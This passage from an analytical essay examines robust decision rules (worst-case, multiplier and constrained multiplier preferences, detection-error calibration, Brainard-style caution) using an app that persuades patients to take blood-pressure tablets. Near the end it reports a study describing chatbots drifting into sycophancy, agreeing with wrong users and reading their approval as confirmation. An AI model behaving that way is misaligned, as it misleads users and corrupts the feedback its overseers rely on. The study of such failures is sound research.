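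Decision theorists call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such failures as the sign of ambiguity in someone's choices. They also create a practical problem for a system that plans over weeks. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that it isn't clear whether opportunities the planner has already passed up should still count. If the nurse's call was available last week but no longer is, the app's choice today depends on whether its designers still count that call as an option.

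### Multiplier preferences

The worst-case rule treats all the models in its set alike and ignores every model outside it. In 2001, Hansen and Sargent adapted methods from control engineering to introduce multiplier preferences, which have no such cutoff. The planner considers every alternative to its baseline model, but penalizes alternatives more the further they are from the baseline.

Let qᵢ be the baseline probability of outcome i, pᵢ its probability under an alternative model, and vᵢ the planner's payoff. For a plan that runs over many steps, each i is a whole course of events and vᵢ is the total reward. The distance from the baseline is the relative entropy,

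R(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become easier to tell apart from data. The plan's robust value is

V = minimum over all p of [ Σ pᵢvᵢ + θ R(p‖q) ]

One can picture this as a game against an opponent who sees the plan and picks the model that hurts it most, subject to a penalty of θ for each unit of relative entropy between that model and the baseline. A large θ keeps the opponent close to the baseline.

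Searching through every possible model sounds hopeless, but the answer has a short formula. The probabilities pᵢ must add up to 1, so attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

vᵢ + θ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + θ + λ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every outcome. So log(pᵢ/qᵢ) must equal −vᵢ/θ plus a constant, which means that

pᵢ = qᵢ e^(−vᵢ/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ qⱼ e^(−vⱼ/θ)

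Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression being minimised is convex in p, so this is the true minimum. To find its value, take logarithms again, which gives log(pᵢ/qᵢ) = −vᵢ/θ − log Z. The penalty is therefore

θ Σ pᵢ (−vᵢ/θ − log Z) = −Σ pᵢvᵢ − θ log Z

Adding the expected payoff, Σ pᵢvᵢ, cancels the first term and leaves

V = −θ log Z = −θ log E[ e^(−v/θ) ]

where E is the average under the baseline model. The planner can calculate its penalised worst case without looking at any model except the baseline.

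The formula for pᵢ shows what the worst-case model looks like. It multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by e^(−vᵢ/θ), which is larger for worse payoffs, and rescales. Hansen and Sargent call this exponential tilting. For the campaign, the two payoffs are 30 points apart, so the odds of suspicion rise by a factor of e^(30/θ). At θ = 50 that factor is 1.82, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into a probability of about 17%. The campaign's robust value is

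−50 × log(0.9 × e^(−0.2) + 0.1 × e^(0.4)) = 6.05

The same calculation for other values of θ gives:

| θ | Chance of suspicion in the worst-case model | Expected payoff under that model | Penalty term | Robust value of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedging (θ infinite) | 10% | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 |
| 100 | 13% | 6.09 | 0.47 | 6.56 |
| 50 | 17% | 4.95 | 1.10 | 6.05 |
| 27.1 | 25% | 2.45 | 2.55 | 5.00 |
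| 10 | 69% | −10.72 | 10.04 | −0.68 |

As θ approaches zero, the campaign's value falls to −20, its worst possible outcome. The notice is worth 5 at every θ, because its value is the same whatever the patient does and so doesn't depend on the probabilities. The app therefore switches from the campaign to the notice when θ falls to about 27.

At that point the worst-case model puts the chance of suspicion at 25%, well above the one in six at which an ordinary planner would give up on the campaign. An ordinary planner that believed in a 25% chance would value the campaign at about 2.5 and reject it, as the worst-case rule did when the touchy model was in its set. The multiplier planner adds back 2.55, the penalty for the 25% model's distance from its baseline, and this brings the campaign level with the notice. The worst-case model therefore depends on the plan and the payoffs, and it isn't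 a forecast.

Christopher Sims, a prominent critic of robust control, thought that decision-makers should work out which beliefs would justify the robust choice and then ask whether those beliefs are reasonable. This check is useful because a designer may have no opinion about whether θ should be 27 but may well have one about whether a quarter of patients could turn suspicious.

The penalty partly addresses Svensson's complaint, since far-fetched models now count for less. But the arbitrariness remains, because somebody has to choose θ, just as somebody had to choose the edge of the set. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows that θ also has to be rescaled along with the payoffs, so its value is meaningful only relative to their scale. If the designers multiplied every score by 100, the switch would come at a θ of about 2,700.

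A more serious limitation is that the hedge depends on the baseline model, which may itself be wrong. Relative entropy is infinite for any model that allows something the baseline rules out. If the app's baseline gave suspicion zero probability, the campaign would be worth 10 at every θ, and more caution would not change the plan. With a baseline probability of one in a thousand and θ at 27, the campaign's robust value is 9.95, barely below its ordinary expected value of 9.97. Developers whose simulated patients almost never lose their temper could apply this method faithfully and get almost no protection from it.

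### Why relative entropy?

The formula's convenience is a poor reason to use it. Decision theorists look for a better reason in axioms, which are simple conditions on how a planner ranks its options. If a criterion follows from conditions that seem reasonable, that is an argument for it.

Multiplier preferences belong to the broad family of variational preferences, in which the planner scores each plan by the minimum, over models p, of expected payoff plus a penalty c(p). The worst-case rule also belongs to this family, with a penalty of zero for models inside its set and infinity for those outside. The conditions that define the family are mild. For instance, the ranking must cover every pair of plans without cycles, a plan that does at least as well in every eventuality must rank at least as high, and a mixture of two equally good plans must not rank below them. Strzalecki proved that adding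 one more condition, Savage's sure-thing principle, leaves θ times relative entropy as the only possible penalty, provided that at least three distinct events matter to the planner.

Under the sure-thing principle, if two plans have the same result in some situation, that result should not affect which plan the planner prefers. The worst-case rule violates this principle. Suppose a third of patients respond only to statistics, and the rest respond either only to a nurse's story or only to a reminder, in unknown proportions. If the app can send either statistics or the story, it sends statistics, because statistics will reach a third of patients and the story might reach nobody. Now suppose the app also sends a reminder with either one. It then chooses the story, because the story and reminder together are certain to reach two thirds of patients, while statistics and the reminder might reach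 only a third. The reminder reaches the same patients whichever message the app chooses, so under the sure-thing principle it should not have changed the choice.

Sims saw such reversals as a reason to reject robust control, partly because a clever opponent can exploit them to sell someone a series of bets that is almost sure to lose. He wanted policymakers to settle on probabilities, however subjective, and use them to average over the possibilities. Barlevy answers that this is a matter of taste, and that many people don't share Sims's taste. In a famous thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, people have no reason to favour either colour in an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls, yet they would rather bet on an urn with 50 of each, a preference that no single set of probabilities explains.

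Barlevy quotes the economist Charles Manski's view that the appeal of the worst-case rule is "personal rather than normative". Personal preference may be enough to justify a planner's own use of the rule, but anyone who wants to require it of others would need a stronger reason.

Multiplier preferences avoid Sims's complaint because they satisfy the sure-thing principle. If the app's baseline puts a third of patients in each group, a multiplier planner is indifferent between statistics and the story, with or without the reminder. But the formula for V ranks plans by the baseline average of −e^(−v/θ), so the app chooses among messages exactly as a planner would if it trusted its baseline completely and disliked variable payoffs. Strzalecki notes that the two planners' choices differ only when they also face known odds, as in Ellsberg's experiment. At θ = 50, the app would value the campaign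 at 6.05 if the 10% were its own estimate, and at 7 if a fair lottery machine decided which patients turned suspicious.

### Models with a rationale, and the ones around them

So far the planner has had either several models that it took at face value or one that it distrusted. Designers usually have several models and distrust them all. For belief updating, they might use both Bayes' rule and the flatter curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiments. There are reasons to use each, but neither is quite right.

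Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call models of this kind structured. Around them lie countless unstructured models, which are just other ways the probabilities might come out, with no theory behind them. Nobody believes in any particular unstructured model. They serve as a "protective belt" in case all the structured ones are wrong. The planner measures how far each unstructured model is from the nearest structured one and charges θ for the distance:

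V = minimum over all p of [ Σ pᵢvᵢ + θ × (smallest R(p‖q) over all structured q) ]

This amounts to calculating the multiplier value for each structured model separately and taking the lowest. At θ = 50 the campaign is worth 7.99 under the easygoing model and 0.65 under the touchy one, so its value is 0.65. That is 1.85 less than its value of 2.5 under the worst-case rule, because this method also accounts for the possibility that even the touchy model may be too optimistic.

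As θ grows, the added protection against misspecification disappears, leaving the plain worst-case rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe a planner that uses this rule as neutral about misspecification. It accounts for uncertainty about which of its models is right, but not for the possibility that all of them are wrong. This matters for any rule about AI systems that influence people, because a developer could test an assistant against the worst of five simulated users and call the result robust. If all five are too polite, the assistant has no protection against rude customers.

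The theory also allows for a planner that can't rank every pair of plans. Such a planner regards one plan as clearly better than another only if it has the higher multiplier value under every structured model. At θ = 50, the campaign has a higher value than the notice under the easygoing model but a lower one under the touchy model, so neither plan is clearly better. The planner still has to act, and the formula for V settles such cases cautiously, here by choosing to send the notice.

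Distrusting the models themselves can lower a plan's value much more than distrusting the weights on them. Hansen and Sargent show that the same exponential formula works for a planner that trusts both models but doubts the 75–25 split between them. With a penalty parameter of 10, that planner values the campaign at 6.63, while a planner that applies the same parameter to the blended 10% model values it at −0.68. Doubts about the weights can never push the value below 2.5, the campaign's value if every patient is touchy, but doubts about the model can push it down to −20. Hansen and Sargent find that using one parameter for both kinds of doubt is too restrictive for many problems.

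### Trusting part of a model

Ordinary multiplier preferences apply the same doubt to every part of the baseline model, so they ignore what the designers know about which parts are more reliable. For instance, designers who built a planner on one of Pohl and colleagues' simulators would have reason to rely on its average predictions but not on its predictions of which comments convince people.

Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, proposed a criterion for cases like this, which they call constrained multiplier preferences. They developed it for statisticians who have to estimate something from data. In their running example, two teams carry out a trial, and the researcher is confident that one team followed the protocol but less sure of the other. The criterion keeps the relative-entropy penalty but allows only models in a set P, which contains those that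 agree with whatever the researcher trusts:

V = minimum over all p in P of [ Σ pᵢvᵢ + θ R(p‖q) ]

If the trusted facts are averages, there is again a formula that uses only the baseline. Write each fact as a quantity φ whose average ought to be zero. Then

V = maximum over β of −θ log E[ e^(−v/θ − βφ) ]

where β is a number (or one number per fact) that a computer can find quickly. Andrews and colleagues supply an axiom for the combination as well. The planner should prefer a plan to a fixed payoff exactly when it can split both into two parts, so that a worst-case planner would accept the first exchange and a multiplier planner the second.

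In the example with statistics, stories and reminders, the designers know that a third of patients respond to statistics and are unsure only how the others divide. Suppose each patient reached is worth 10 and θ is 10. An ordinary multiplier planner values statistics and the story equally, at 2.37, even though it has better information about statistics. If the planner instead holds the known third fixed, it values statistics at 3.33 and the story at 2.53, which seems a better use of the evidence. But when the reminder goes out too, it values statistics at 5.87 and the story at 6.67, which is again the reversal that Sims objected to. A planner that treats some of its probabilities as more reliable than others can't always satisfy the sure-thing principle.

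Andrews and colleagues also found that hedging sometimes changes nothing. When the penalty for an error is the square of its size, and the researcher either trusts no particular facts or trusts only averages, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate remains the best choice in large samples, however much the researcher distrusts the model. This is probably because overestimates and underestimates of the same size carry the same penalty, so caution gives no reason to move the estimate up or down. The campaign is different because failure does far more harm than success does good, and a safe alternative is available. Whether hedging generally makes a persuader milder will depend on details like these.

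## How much should a planner hedge, and does more data remove the need?

Multiplier preferences leave the choice of θ to the designer, and that choice can change what the system does. The blood-pressure app sends the pushy campaign at a θ of 30 and the neutral notice at 25. Barlevy suggested guarding only against models that past data cannot easily reject. Economists have applied that idea to choosing θ by using the detection-error probability, which is the chance of picking the wrong one of two models after testing them on a given amount of data.

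Under this approach, a planner with more data should hedge less, and a service with enough users should hardly hedge at all. Whether that is right depends on what the data are about.

### Choosing theta by what the data can rule out

The designer starts with a trial value of θ and works out the worst-case model it implies. Now imagine a statistician who has as much data as the planner and knows that either the baseline or the worst-case model produced it, but not which. The statistician calculates how probable the data are under each model and picks the model that makes them more probable. This is a likelihood-ratio test. The detection-error probability averages the two ways it can go wrong:

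error = ½ × P(picks worst case, if baseline is true) + ½ × P(picks baseline, if worst case is true)

At an error rate of 50%, the statistician does no better than chance at telling the worst-case model from the baseline. When the rate is near zero, the data almost rule out the worst-case model. Lowering θ moves the worst-case model further from the baseline, which reduces the error rate. The designer lowers θ until the error rate reaches a chosen level, such as 10%.

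For the campaign, a θ of about 27 implies a worst-case model in which 25% of patients turn suspicious, compared with 10% in the baseline. Suppose the app has tried the campaign on 20 patients, and a statistician has to choose between the two models. The statistician will pick the 25% model if four or more patients turned suspicious. This choice is wrong 13% of the time if the true chance is 10%, and 23% of the time if it is 25%. The average error is 18%, so it is reasonable to worry about the 25% model. With 200 patients, the average error is only about 0.2%, and the same worry is hard to defend.

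If the designers settle on a 10% error, the app with 20 patients can guard against a chance of suspicion as high as 33%. θ is then about 20 and the campaign is worth 4.0, so the app sends the notice. The app with 200 patients can guard against a chance of only up to 16%. θ is then about 56 and the campaign is worth 6.2, so the app sends the campaign. The two apps have the same baseline and payoffs, and differ only in how many patients they have tried the campaign on.

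This also solves the problem that θ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, because the procedure rescales θ along with them.

### A formula, and the levels economists use

Often the calculation takes one line. Suppose both models predict a normal distribution of the same width, with means that lie d standard deviations apart. The likelihood-ratio test picks whichever mean is closer to the average of the data. It therefore goes wrong when that average strays more than d/2 from the true mean in the direction of the other one. The average of T independent observations has a standard deviation of 1/√T, so

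error = Φ(−√T d / 2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula suits multiplier preferences because exponential tilting turns one normal distribution into another with a shifted mean and the same width, provided that the payoff rises in a straight line with the outcome. If one standard deviation of the outcome is worth λ, the shift is d = λ/θ. At a fixed error, then, θ grows with the square root of T, and a hundred times as much data calls for a θ ten times as large.

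Economists had been estimating these errors by running 200,000 or more simulations for each value of θ. *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* (Okubo, 2018) proves that the formula is exact for several standard models of economic growth.

Shares have earned much more than safe assets, and a standard model accounts for the gap only if investors have a risk-aversion parameter of around 50. The economist Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found risk aversion like that in how people choose insurance deductibles or buy lottery tickets. In *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) answered that most of what looks like extreme risk aversion could be doubt about the model of growth. They therefore set θ according to how hard the investors' worst-case model would be to detect.

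With 235 quarters of American data, Barillas and colleagues needed an error rate between 1% and 5% to match asset prices, and Okubo puts it at about 3%. These figures are estimates of how much doubt would explain the prices, not recommendations. Even 3% leaves little room for doubt, since the statistician would identify the right model 97 times in 100. QuantEcon's lecture on the same work, *Doubts or Variability?*, uses 10% and calls it conservative. Over 235 quarters, a 10% error rate allows a shift of 0.167 standard deviations.

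Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, worked through a range of shifts for 200 quarters. A shift of 0.2 gives an error of 7.9%, and a shift of 0.4 gives 0.2%. They considered shifts somewhat below 0.2 hard to detect and a shift of 0.4 easy. They acknowledged that the test is in some ways too simple, because it compares only two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand, and counts both mistakes as equally bad. A designer who thinks overlooking a harm is much worse than a false alarm would want a level below 10%, which allows more caution, but the method doesn't determine how far below.

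Holding the error fixed works better than holding θ fixed. Okubo analyzes two growth models, one with permanent shocks and one with shocks that fade. Matching asset prices takes a θ of about 4.1 in one model and 0.8 in the other, but the errors are nearly the same, at 3.0% and 2.8%. A designer who copied θ from one application to another could therefore require a very different amount of caution.

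### What happens with a hundred million observations

At a 10% error, the formula gives a shift of 2.56/√T. The table's belief column again assumes that patients' answers scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suspicion is a yes-or-no outcome, so its column uses the corresponding calculation for proportions.

| Observations (T) | Shift still plausible, in standard deviations | The same shift in a patient's belief | Chance of suspicion still plausible | θ | Robust value of the campaign |
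|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 2.9 points | 33% | 20 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 0.18 | 0.9 points | 16% | 56 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.13 points | 10.8% | 360 | 6.9 |
| 100 million | 0.00026 | 0.0013 points | 10.01% | 35,000 | 7.0 |

Without a hedge, the app would value the campaign at 7. With 100 million observations, the hedge lowers that value by about a thousandth of a point. A rule that tied caution to detection error would therefore require almost no caution from the largest services, which influence the most people.

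Small errors can matter more than this suggests if they accumulate. In QuantEcon's calculation, a consumer who guards against a shift of 0.167 would give up about 8.7% of consumption to be free of the doubt, but only 0.25% to be free of ordinary economic ups and downs. The shift is hard to detect in any one quarter, but it lowers growth in every quarter. Likewise, an app with 10,000 observations could have an undetected error of 0.13 points per message, which adds up to 13 points over 100 messages. With 100 million observations, the total over 100 messages would be only 0.13 points, so accumulation doesn't justify hedging at that scale.

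### Which observations count

The stronger objection is that T, the number in the first column, should count only observations that help distinguish the two models. If the models disagree only about a message the app has never sent, T is zero. The formula then gives an error of 50% for every possible shift, so the data do not limit which shifts the planner may hedge against.

More data may not reveal a model's error if it all comes from settings where the error doesn't show up. For example, a Mexican programme paid families to keep their children in school. Economists fitted a model of schooling decisions to data from villages randomly left out of the programme, then used it to predict the effect of the payments. In *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, Bonhomme and Weidner (2018) consider the possibility that taking part carried a stigma that changed how much families valued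 school. Villages without the programme would have no such stigma, so data from them couldn't reveal it, however many villages were included.

Bonhomme and Weidner also use detection error to decide how far the truth might lie from their model, and they let that distance shrink as the sample grows. They say they do this partly to make the mathematics manageable, since it keeps the error from a wrong model about as large as the error from limited data, so that both stay in the calculation. This is a sensible way to study estimators, but it gives no reason to think that a large company's model of people is nearly right.

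A service can reduce the problem by testing new messages on a random sample of users before relying on them. This works well for a reworded reminder, but less well for harm that takes years to appear or for a chatbot, which writes a new message almost every time it replies. Most of these replies resemble earlier ones, so T is not zero for all of them. But the designers have to judge which resemblances matter, and that judgement comes from a human model.

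Pooling data across patients raises a similar problem. If 100 million observations come from 5 million patients, the app has an average of 20 for each. It may estimate the average response almost perfectly and still be unable to rule out a 2.9-point error about the patient it is writing to. Data on other patients help by showing how much people vary, and so how unusual this patient would have to be for an error that large, but using them requires an assumption about the shape of that variation. Bonhomme and Weidner also examine this case, with many people and few observations of each. When the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, these data often cannot determine even the average effect without an assumption of this kind, no matter how many people there are.

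Waiting for more data on the individual takes too long. An app that sends one message a week needs about 657 weeks, or nearly 13 years, to narrow the plausible error to half a point at the 10% level. Anderson and colleagues justify lasting caution in much the same way. Their planner gives the near future more weight than the distant future, and ruling out the alternatives would take so long that the planner treats misspecification as permanent.

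The patient will also have changed by then. Old observations describe someone who had not yet had a stroke, or had not yet grown tired of the app. If the planner discards old data to keep up, T stops growing. A service with millions of users can still track changes in the average, because it collects plenty of new data daily. But it can't track a change in one patient this way, or a reaction that will appear only after people have lived with a new tactic for some time.

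### Settling on the least wrong model

Even with plenty of relevant data, a planner can draw the wrong conclusion if its list of models leaves out the true one. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that, as data accumulate, a Bayesian learner in this position becomes certain of the least wrong model on its list, meaning the one with the smallest relative entropy from the truth.

This is what happened with the patient who dislikes being pushed, whose belief falls 5 points with each message when the app's two models predict rises of 10 and 2. For normal distributions of equal width, relative entropy is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance. The distance from the truth is

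15² / 50 = 4.5 for "trusting"

7² / 50 = 0.98 for "sceptic"

The sceptic model is less wrong by 3.52, so each typical answer favours it by a factor of e^3.52, or about 34. After six messages the odds in its favour are about 1.5 billion to one, so the app has become more confident, but the extra data has not made it more accurate.

The same six answers would be enough to reveal the mistake if someone tested for it. The sceptic model's prediction is off by 7 points, or 1.4 standard deviations. A statistician using those answers to choose between that model and one that predicts a 5-point fall would choose wrongly only about 4% of the time, according to the formula. But the app never makes that comparison, because the second model isn't on its list. More data helps designers who check whether their best model predicts well, as well as whether it beats its rivals, because they can catch errors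 of this kind.

### When the planner's own policy hides the evidence

A planner also chooses what data it gets. Suppose an app assumes that every campaign has the same chance of making a patient suspicious, and sends a campaign every month to 1,000 patients. In fact, 200 patients can't stand being pushed and delete the app after the first campaign, while the other 800 never object. After twelve months the app has sent 9,800 campaigns and lost 200 patients, so it estimates the chance of suspicion at 2%. It then values a single campaign for a new group of 1,000 patients at 9.4. The true chance for this group is 20%, so the campaign is worth only 4, less than the notice's 5. After the campaign, another 200 patients leave, but the estimate rises only to 3.7%.

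More data made this estimate worse. Each month the app added 800 observations of people who had already shown they could tolerate it, and none of the people who had left. An app that made the same assumption but sent each patient only one campaign would have estimated 20%. Berk's result still holds for both apps, but which model is least wrong now depends on what the planner does.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply a general theory of this effect to AI systems, building on work by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. If a policy π takes action a with probability π(a), the learner ends up with the model m that minimises

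Σ π(a) R(true response to a ‖ response to a predicted by m)

Actions that the policy never takes have zero weight, so a model can be completely wrong about them without fitting the data any worse. A policy is in equilibrium when it is optimal under the model that best fits the data the policy produces. Sending campaigns every month is close to such an equilibrium, because it produces a low estimate, which is a reason to keep sending them.

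Xu and colleagues study several cases, including sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. If a system's models can't separate users' approval from accuracy, it agrees with people, they approve, and it treats their approval as confirmation that agreeing was correct. The theory also allows for learners that never settle on one behaviour. A system might alternate between two behaviours because the data from each make the other look better. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models fit these predictions, with safe behaviour appearing only within limited ranges of the rewards. They conclude that designers should work on what a system can believe as well as what it is rewarded for.

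Their claim that such failures are "structural necessities" seems too strong. The theory assumes a system that fits a set of world models to its data and then acts optimally on the best of them. The blood-pressure app works that way, but for a chatbot with no written-down model, this is only one interpretation of what training does. Even if that interpretation is wrong, a large volume of data from one policy is weak evidence about what would happen under another.

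Hedging can create this kind of trap, and it does not necessarily get a planner out of one. Under the 10% rule, the app that had tried the campaign on 20 patients sent the notice. It would need results from about 40 patients to switch to the campaign, but it no longer sends campaigns, so it will never get those results. If the baseline is right, every later patient gets a message worth 2 points less than the campaign, and nothing the app observes will show that its caution was unnecessary.

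Formenti's master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), studies situations like this among large populations of players who see only part of what others do. The players know that their models are approximations and plan robustly against the error. They can still get stuck, each choosing the best response to beliefs that their own play never gives them a chance to disprove. Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of outcomes in which they can get stuck. Greater aversion to uncertainty does not reliably shrink or enlarge that set.

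For the app, better feedback would mean continuing to send the campaign to a few randomly chosen patients and recording who leaves as carefully as who stays. Another 20 patients would be enough to reach 40. If the baseline is right, the trial gains 2 points per patient. If the true chance of suspicion is 25%, it loses 2.5 points per patient, and about five of the 20 delete the app that reminds them to take their tablets.

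## Does hedging make a planner push less?

When the blood-pressure app had to choose between the pushy campaign and the neutral notice, more caution moved it toward the notice because the campaign was the only risky option. If a planner can instead choose how hard to push, caution about its human model may make it push less, just as hard, or twice as hard, depending on its goal and on the models it guards against.

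### Brainard's argument for doing less

In 1967 the economist William Brainard considered a policymaker who wants to bring some quantity to a target but doesn't know exactly how strongly their actions affect that quantity. Barlevy's *Policymaking under uncertainty* gives a simple version of this problem that carries over easily to a person's beliefs.

Let g be the gap between the person's belief and the planner's target, and a the planner's effort. Responsiveness averages k, so effort a closes ka of the gap on average, but it varies around k with variance σ². If the planner's loss is the square of the distance by which it misses, its expected loss is

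(g − ka)² + σ²a²

The first term comes from missing on average. The second is the unpredictability that the effort itself creates, because more effort magnifies any error in k. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

−2k(g − ka) + 2σ²a = 0

and therefore

a = g / (k + σ²/k)

A planner that is sure of k uses g/k, which closes the gap completely. When k is uncertain, the planner pushes less, accepting a small miss on average in exchange for a more predictable result.

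Suppose the app's goal is to move a patient's belief from 40% to exactly 50%, the level the evidence supports. A minute of a nurse's recorded explanation raises the average patient's belief by 10 points. If 10 points is one unit of belief and a minute is one unit of effort, g and k are both 1. An app that plans as if its model is correct plays one minute.

Now suppose responsiveness could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 (5 to 15 points a minute), with every value equally likely. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared, divided by 12, so σ² is 1/12. The app then uses 1/(1 + 1/12), or about 0.92, so it plays for 55 seconds and leaves the average patient at 49.2%. This lowers the expected loss from 1/12 to 1/13, so moderate doubt produces little restraint and little benefit.

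Uncertainty about the gap itself normally doesn't make the planner push less. If the app has only a rough estimate of the patient's starting belief, the error in that estimate adds the same amount to the expected loss at every level of effort, so the best level of effort doesn't change.

Brainard's result became popular with central bankers. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, quote Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, explaining a decision in 2019: "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". They also point out that Brainard's paper contains exceptions. If the patients whose doubts are deeper than the app estimates also respond best to an explanation, extra effort has the most effect where the gap is widest. If c is the covariance between the unknown part of the gap and responsiveness, the best effort becomes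 (kg + c)/(k² + σ²). In the example, the app plays more than a minute once c exceeds 1/12.

### The same doubt with a different goal

A worst-case planner judges each level of effort by the largest miss that any responsiveness between 0.5 and 1.5 could produce. With effort a, the least responsive patient ends up 1 − 0.5a short of the target, and the most responsive ends up 1.5a − 1 past it. More effort shrinks the first miss and enlarges the second, so the best the app can do is to make them equal:

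1 − 0.5a = 1.5a − 1

The solution is a = 1, so an app that plans for the worst case plays a full minute, as it would if its model were assumed correct. The largest possible miss is then 5 points. Playing 55 seconds would leave the least responsive patient 5.4 points short. Planning for the worst case therefore makes the app push slightly harder here than averaging would.

The difference is much larger if the app has to get the patient past a threshold. Suppose the patient takes the tablets if their belief reaches 50% and not otherwise. The app scores 3 if they take the tablets and loses 1 for each minute of their time. An app that trusts its model still plays one minute. A worst-case app has to bring even the least responsive patient to the threshold, which means

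0.5a ≥ 1

so it plays two minutes. Its score is then 1 whatever the patient is like, which beats the zero it would get for doing nothing. The average patient ends at 60% and the most responsive at 70%. Whether an overshoot like that harms anyone depends on what the app is promoting.

Averaging doesn't restrain this app either. With every responsiveness from 0.5 to 1.5 equally likely, effort a succeeds with probability 1.5 − 1/a (for efforts between two thirds and 2). The expected score is therefore

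3(1.5 − 1/a) − a

which is highest when a² = 3, or at about 1.73 minutes. Brainard's restraint came from a goal that penalises going too far as heavily as not going far enough. Under a goal that ignores overshooting, both kinds of planner respond to doubt with extra effort.

| How the app plans | Effort to hit 50% exactly | Effort to get past 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts its model (responsiveness 1) | 1 | 1 |
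| Averages over 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.92 | 1.73 |
| Worst case over 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Averages over −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Worst case over −0.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The model set matters as much as the goal. Barlevy shows that when every responsiveness in the set is positive, the worst-case planner with an exact target divides the gap by the midpoint of the range. In the example, the midpoint equals the baseline, so doubt doesn't change how long the app plays. If the range ran from 0.5 to 2.5, the app would play two thirds of a minute, because overshooting would be the bigger danger. With a range of 0.2 to 1.2, it would play 1.43 minutes.

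Barlevy adds that a range based on past data will usually be symmetric, unless errors are harder to detect in one direction. An app whose designers set its range by detection error might therefore push as hard as before. But designers who know from other evidence that their simulated patients are too easily persuaded have good reason to extend the range downward, which makes a worst-case app push harder.

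### When the message might backfire

The last two rows of the table allow for backfire. With a responsiveness of −0.5, a minute of explanation moves the patient 5 points away from the tablets. A worst-case app that aims for exactly 50% then does nothing. Silence misses the target by 1, while any positive effort a leaves a patient with that responsiveness 1 + 0.5a away. Pushing in the opposite direction doesn't help, because it would move a responsive patient away from the target. The app with a threshold also does nothing, since no amount of effort guarantees success and every minute is penalized.

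The worst-case app's behavior changes abruptly as the range widens. If the designers assume responsiveness lies between 0.01 and 1.99, the app aiming at 50% plays a full minute. If they widen the range to −0.01 to 2.01, it plays nothing. Compared with playing the full minute, this improves its worst result by a tenth of a percentage point. But if responsiveness is really 1, the full minute would have hit the target, while playing nothing misses it by 10 points. An averaging app's effort would barely change, falling from 0.754 to 0.746.

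Barlevy objects that in such cases an extreme possibility determines the whole plan. This seems fair, since a few patients who dislike being pushed could stop the app from prompting anyone, or have no effect, depending on which patient models the designers happen to include in the set.

Multiplier preferences avoid the jump. Suppose the baseline model makes responsiveness normally distributed with a mean of 1 and the same variance of 1/12, so that fewer than one patient in 3,000 backfires. The app again aims at 50%. As the penalty parameter θ falls, its best effort falls smoothly:

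| θ (a 10-point miss counts as a loss of 1) | Effort | Upper limit on effort |
|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 0.92 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The upper limit on effort comes from the imaginary opponent who picks the worst-case model. Shifting average responsiveness by z standard deviations adds a penalty of θz²/2 and moves the result by σaz, where a is the app's effort. For large shifts, the squared miss therefore grows by about σ²a²z². If σ²a² is larger than θ/2, the loss grows faster than the penalty, and the opponent can make the plan look infinitely bad. To prevent this, the app has to keep its effort below √(θ/2)/σ.

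### The argument among monetary economists

Economists found the same split when they applied worst-case methods to central banks. A central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation without knowing exactly how strongly inflation will respond, which is the kind of problem Brainard had in mind. Yet from about 1999, studies repeatedly found that robust policies reacted more strongly to bad news than ordinary ones did. Barlevy cites a 2007 speech in which Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said that concern about the worst case could amplify a policy's response.

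Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, tested how general this was. They used a two-equation model of the American economy and a simple rule that sets the interest rate from inflation and how far output is above or below its sustainable level. With no doubt about the model, the best rule raised the interest rate by 2.71 points for each extra point of inflation and 1.58 points for each extra per cent of output. A rule designed for the worst combination of shocks and model errors raised it by 6.42 and 2.75 points. Another, designed to limit the largest single miss, raised it by 4.80 and 3.33 points.

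Their explanation resembles the threshold example. The worst case for a central bank is an economy that becomes unstable when left alone and hardly responds to interest rates. If the economy might be like that, the bank has to react strongly. But if the baseline model is right, these strong reactions make the economy more volatile than necessary.

The robust rules became milder as Onatski and Stock narrowed the ways the model could be wrong. When errors in the model could vary over time but the shocks were no longer part of the worst case, the responses fell to 3.2 and 2.3, only slightly above the ordinary rule. When they allowed only errors that stay fixed over time, the response to inflation dropped further and approached the minimum needed for stability. In a simplified version where only the effect of output on inflation was uncertain, every ordinary rule was as robust as any rule could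 be.

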